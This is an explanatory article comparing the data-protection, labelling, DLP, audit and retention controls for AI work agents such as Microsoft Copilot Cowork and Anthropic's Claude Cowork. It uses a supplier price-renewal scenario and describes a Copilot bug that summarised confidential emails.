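Copilot Cowork is the best-documented case. Its controls are part of Purview, Microsoft's suite of data security and compliance tools. Microsoft documents them separately from the controls for the rest of Copilot because long tasks across several applications can behave differently. Administrators therefore can't assume that Purview does the same things for Cowork as it does for the rest of Copilot.

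### Using the data

A sensitivity label is a classification, such as "Confidential", attached to a file or message. It can encrypt the file and give each person specific rights to it. The VIEW right lets someone open the file, and the EXTRACT right lets them copy its contents. Microsoft's Purview guide for Cowork says a user needs both before the agent can return encrypted data. An employee with only VIEW could read the contracts spreadsheet but couldn't have Cowork work with it, so in this case the agent can do less than its user. According to Microsoft's deployment advice, ordinary Copilot doesn't summarise the file for such a user but can give them a link to it.

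Data loss prevention (DLP) rules detect sensitive data and block or record its use or transfer. Microsoft described two kinds for Copilot in November 2025. One stops Copilot from processing files and emails with a particular label, and the other stops it from answering a prompt that contains sensitive data, such as a card number.

Cowork became generally available in June 2026 without either. techpartner.news' *Microsoft rolls out Copilot Cowork* lists DLP as "coming soon", although Microsoft already supported it in ordinary Copilot. A roadmap entry that Microsoft (2026) published on 8 September still listed DLP for Cowork as "in development", with a preview due that month and general availability in October. So for at least twelve weeks, companies that used DLP to keep confidential files out of ordinary Copilot couldn't apply the same rule to Cowork, which can send email.

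Browser tasks were an exception, because the company's existing DLP policies already cover the employee's browser, according to Microsoft's administration guide.

A roadmap date is only a plan, but a company can check whether the rule works by labelling a harmless test file and asking Cowork to summarise it.

### The confidential-email fault

Even long-established controls are worth testing. In early 2026, Copilot Chat, the question-and-answer part of Copilot, summarised emails labelled confidential in companies whose DLP rules prohibited it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's service advisory, CW1226324, which attributes the fault to a "code issue". Copilot picked up labelled messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders, though apparently not from others. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and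 the advisory is dated 3 February. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix, which it expected to complete by 24 February.

In Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, a Microsoft spokesperson said nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is probably true, since the messages were the users' own. But the main complaint is that Copilot processed the messages at all, when the companies had written the rule to keep them out of AI processing even if the user could read them. The spokesperson conceded that Copilot hadn't behaved as Microsoft intended.

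Windows Report says Microsoft hadn't disclosed how many users or organisations the fault affected. Microsoft classed it as an advisory, which usually means a limited problem.

The fault predates Cowork and involved a tool that only answers questions. An agent with the same fault could put the summary in an email to someone else. Office 365 for IT Pros also points out that Sent Items is an obvious folder to check before releasing a rule about confidential email, since such messages end up there. Its writer tested the fix by sending a labelled message about an invented project and asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. A company could repeat this simple test after every major update.

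### Sending it elsewhere

DLP for Cowork may prevent less data loss than its name suggests. The roadmap entry lists three functions: preventing Cowork from using labelled sources, blocking prompts that contain certain types of sensitive information, and keeping sensitive prompts out of Bing web searches. Only the third controls what leaves the agent rather than what goes into it, and it wouldn't apply to an email to a supplier.

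For email, a company has to rely on its ordinary DLP rules, which can block sensitive data in messages to outside addresses. These rules probably also apply when Cowork sends a message from an employee's mailbox, because the mail system handles it like any other, but the company should test this.

Other applications need their own rules. Collab365's *Purview brings data protection rules to external services* reports that a Purview preview that began in August 2026 lets administrators write DLP rules for Google Workspace, Box, Dropbox, Salesforce and several other outside services. Slack isn't among the services the article lists. Collab365 adds that a small team could easily leave an old rule running in another Microsoft tool while building a new one for the same service.

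### Keeping the classification

When Cowork creates an item in Word, PowerPoint or Outlook from a labelled file, the item automatically gets the same label, along with the label's encryption and any footer, such as "Confidential" at the bottom of each page. If there are several sources, the item gets the label with the highest priority, a number that the company's administrators set.

Microsoft's list omits Excel workbooks, PDFs and images, all of which Cowork can create. The Excel omission may be an oversight, because the same guide mentions Excel as an application that displays labels. Until Microsoft clarifies this, a company should assume that a new workbook made from the contracts spreadsheet may have no label.

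Taking the highest-priority label works well when labels form a scale from public to secret, but less well when they stand for different groups of people. If one file has a "Purchasing only" label with priority 5 and another has a "Finance only" label with priority 6, a report that draws on both gets the finance label. Everyone in finance can then read the purchasing data in it, including people who can't open the purchasing file. Preventing this would require restricting the report to people who can read both files.

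A user can also replace an inherited label, or remove it if the company hasn't made labels mandatory. Cowork also checks the user's rights to encrypted files that have no label, but anything it creates from them isn't automatically protected.

None of this helps if the original file is unlabelled. Microsoft announced on its *information protection and governance* blog in November 2026 that Purview can now automatically label up to 500,000 files a day, compared with 100,000 before. At the maximum rate, labelling 20 million files would take 40 days instead of 200. Microsoft also plans a January 2027 preview of DLP rules that stop Copilot from using sensitive data in unlabelled files, but didn't say in the announcement whether the rules will cover Cowork.

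### Recording what happened

Microsoft's audit log records Cowork's prompts and responses. An entry can show which Microsoft 365 service was involved, which files Cowork opened and what labels they had. Typical events include starting a conversation, running a scheduled prompt, starting a browser task, uploading a file and adding a plugin. The log also records when Cowork creates a file in OneDrive.

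These examples don't include approvals or refusals. Microsoft calls the list "typical", so it may record them anyway, but a company that might have to prove who approved an email should check. The only file references the guide mentions are to files stored in Microsoft 365. An investigator would probably also need Salesforce's log to trace a change the agent made to a record there.

Microsoft says Cowork's activity appears in Purview's activity explorer but not in its "Apps and agents" dashboard or on its AI observability page. A security team that checks only those two pages could wrongly conclude that nobody in the company uses Cowork.

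Purview can also search the records using its Insider Risk Management tool, which has a template for risky AI use that looks for prompt injection and access to protected material. The alerts show investigators where to look, but they may arrive after the agent has sent the email.

The records are sensitive too. If the employee's prompt mentions the highest price the company would accept, anyone who can read prompts in activity explorer can see that price, even without access to the contracts spreadsheet.

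### Storage and legal search

Microsoft stores the user's prompts and Cowork's responses in the user's mailbox, and the files Cowork creates in the user's OneDrive. Purview's eDiscovery tool, which companies use to find evidence for legal cases, can search both. It covers full conversation transcripts, files Cowork created, files the user uploaded, and the text of scheduled prompts and the conversation from each run. It can also prevent the deletion of anything that a case might need.

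The weekly renewal would therefore add 52 searchable conversations a year. If the supplier later disputes the price, the company could use them to show which message the agent took it from. They could also hurt the company if a court orders it to hand over a transcript in which the employee discussed the company's negotiating position.

Retention rules set how long a company must keep data and when it must delete it. Petri's *Microsoft Brings Copilot Cowork to General Availability with New Compliance Controls* lists Data Lifecycle Management, the Purview tool for such rules, among those that support Cowork. A company still has to write a rule for the transcripts of Cowork conversations. Otherwise, it might delete an old contract on schedule but keep conversations that quote from it. This matters most for personal data, which the GDPR doesn't allow companies to keep in identifiable form for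 longer than they need it.

### The renewal, from spreadsheet to email

Suppose the contracts spreadsheet has a "Confidential" label that encrypts it so that only the company's staff can open it, and the employee asks Copilot Cowork to handle the renewal. The table assumes that DLP for Cowork works as Microsoft's roadmap describes.

| Step | Sensitivity label | DLP | Copy or record left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
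| Read the supplier's emails | Usually none, since they come from outside | No effect unless a rule excludes outside email | Prompt and response in the transcript |
| Open the spreadsheet | Cowork checks for VIEW and EXTRACT | A rule against using confidential files would stop the task here | Log entry with the file and its label |
| Change the price | The existing label should stay | No effect | The edited file |
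| Post in the team's chat | Chat posts aren't on Microsoft's inheritance list | A chat rule may detect known types of sensitive data | The post, kept under the chat application's rules |
| Email the supplier | The reply may inherit "Confidential" | An email rule may block it | The sent email, and the supplier's copy |

A rule against using confidential files applies to the whole spreadsheet, so it can't let the agent read the packaging supplier's row and hide the others. The company would have to exempt the file, split it up or have someone update the price by hand.

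Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) describes a control that stops Copilot from using emails from outside the company as sources. It is due to become generally available in June 2027. If Microsoft extended the control to Cowork, it could keep an attacker's instructions away from the model, but it would also exclude the supplier's new price unless the company could exempt that supplier.

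The chat post is the weakest point. Once the agent copies a price out of the encrypted file and into a message, the price is ordinary text without a label. DLP rules can recognise a card number by its fixed format, but nothing in the format of 51,600 identifies it as a confidential price. The company could write a rule for messages that contain both a supplier's name and an amount in euros, but it would also catch many legitimate posts in a purchasing channel.

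The email has the opposite problem. If Cowork treats the spreadsheet as one of its sources, the reply gets the "Confidential" label even if it contains only the price that the supplier proposed. The label's encryption then prevents the supplier from reading the reply, so the employee removes the label. After a few months of this, the employee might remove it just as quickly from a reply that contains other suppliers' prices. Neither the sandbox nor a gateway that checks recipients would prevent that leak. A DLP rule that blocks labelled email to outside addresses would, but it would also block the harmless replies.

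### Model suppliers, the EU boundary and plugins

A work agent can send data to companies other than its vendor. Anthropic's models ran Copilot Cowork from the start, so Anthropic became a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026), a notice from 30 March, says the setting that allows Anthropic to handle this data was on by default. But customers based in the EU had to enable Cowork itself, which was off by default because of the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process its European customers' data in Europe.

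In June, Microsoft said in *Copilot Cowork generally available today* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complies with the EU Data Boundary when Cowork uses it. The notice includes no such statement about the Claude models. Administrators can turn off individual models, so a European company could allow only those that Microsoft confirms stay within the boundary. It would need to check each model's current status, because Microsoft adds models often.

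The June notice also says that Cowork supports data residency "at rest", which concerns where Microsoft stores the data. Microsoft could store a company's transcripts in Germany while a model in another country processes them. A company whose rules also cover processing needs a separate commitment about where that happens.

Plugins send data to still more companies. The legal AI company Harvey, the credit-rating company Moody's and the project-management company monday.com all offer plugins for Cowork. If the employee had Cowork use a legal plugin to check the supplier's contract, the plugin's publisher would have to receive at least the clauses being checked. Microsoft's retention rules and legal search cover the copy in Cowork's transcript, but the publisher's own terms govern the copy it receives. An administrator would do best to read those terms before allowing the plugin.

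### Claude Cowork

At first, Anthropic's agent, Cowork, had far weaker records than Microsoft's. A March 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* says that Cowork activity does not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which lets a company's own software retrieve records of how staff use Claude. Anthropic told customers not to enable Cowork for regulated work if they needed an audit trail.

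The Compliance API now covers Cowork on desktop, web and mobile in a beta for Enterprise customers, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. Each session record contains the prompts, responses and tool calls, with the user's identity and timestamps. The announcement doesn't mention the audit-log export, which is a separate download. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, that export never includes the content of chats or files.

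The beta still excludes sessions that use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platform. A company might choose one of these platforms to control where its conversations are stored, but it would then lose this central record of them.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, the history of local sessions stays on the user's computer, outside Anthropic's standard retention policies, and administrators can't delete it centrally. Enterprise administrators can retrieve only the past 30 days of these sessions through the Compliance API. If the supplier disputed a price three months after a local run, the record might exist only on one laptop. A company can avoid this by exporting the sessions every week.

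Anthropic also offers a stream of events that a company can feed into its security software. The stream records tool calls, the files that Claude read or changed, and whether each action was approved manually or automatically, according to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*. The approval record would help a company find out whether anyone looked at the email to the supplier. Anthropic warns that the stream doesn't replace audit logging for compliance. A new beta feature also lets a company run its own endpoint detection software inside the virtual machine used for local sessions. Previously, endpoint detection software couldn't monitor that virtual machine.

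When Claude uses a browser, Anthropic's automated safety checks can see the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy. If that screenshot shows a supplier's portal, keeping it creates another copy of the company's prices.

| | Microsoft Copilot Cowork | Anthropic's Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent use the data? | Checks the rights on encrypted files; DLP due in autumn 2026 | Limited by the user's permissions and the connectors that the company allows |
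| May the data leave? | The company's own email and browser rules | Network rules for code, approval for writes through connectors |
| Does a new file keep its label? | Yes in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook | Anthropic's guide describes no such feature |
| Is there a record? | Audit log and activity explorer | Compliance API (beta, Enterprise only) and event stream |
| Where are the transcripts? | The user's mailbox | The user's Claude account, or the user's computer for local sessions |

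Microsoft may soon fill part of the gap in Anthropic's product. In January 2027, it plans to preview DLP rules for agents that run on Windows computers, including Claude's desktop app. The rules can block a tool call that contains sensitive information, so they could check an email before the agent sends it. Microsoft doesn't mention checking outgoing email in the roadmap entry for its own Cowork.

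### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google also sell compliance tools. ChatGPT Enterprise has an interface for exporting records, and Google Workspace has labels, DLP rules and a legal search service called Vault. But these tools may not fully cover ChatGPT Work or Google's universal agent. Anthropic's Compliance API existed before it covered Claude Cowork, and Microsoft had DLP for Copilot before it had DLP for Copilot Cowork. A customer should therefore ask whether each tool covers the specific agent they plan to use.

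The most important question about OpenAI's products is what they record. The desktop version of ChatGPT Work can click and type in local applications, and a log of connector calls wouldn't show those actions. Storage is also a question for OpenAI's shared agents. A run can continue after the person who started it has left, so someone has to decide who can read or delete its transcript.

The biggest uncertainty with Google's agent is classification. The agent can connect to Microsoft Office, so it could read a Word file labeled "Confidential" and write a summary in Google Docs. Google Workspace has its own label system, and a company that uses both should find out during the private preview whether the summary gets any label.
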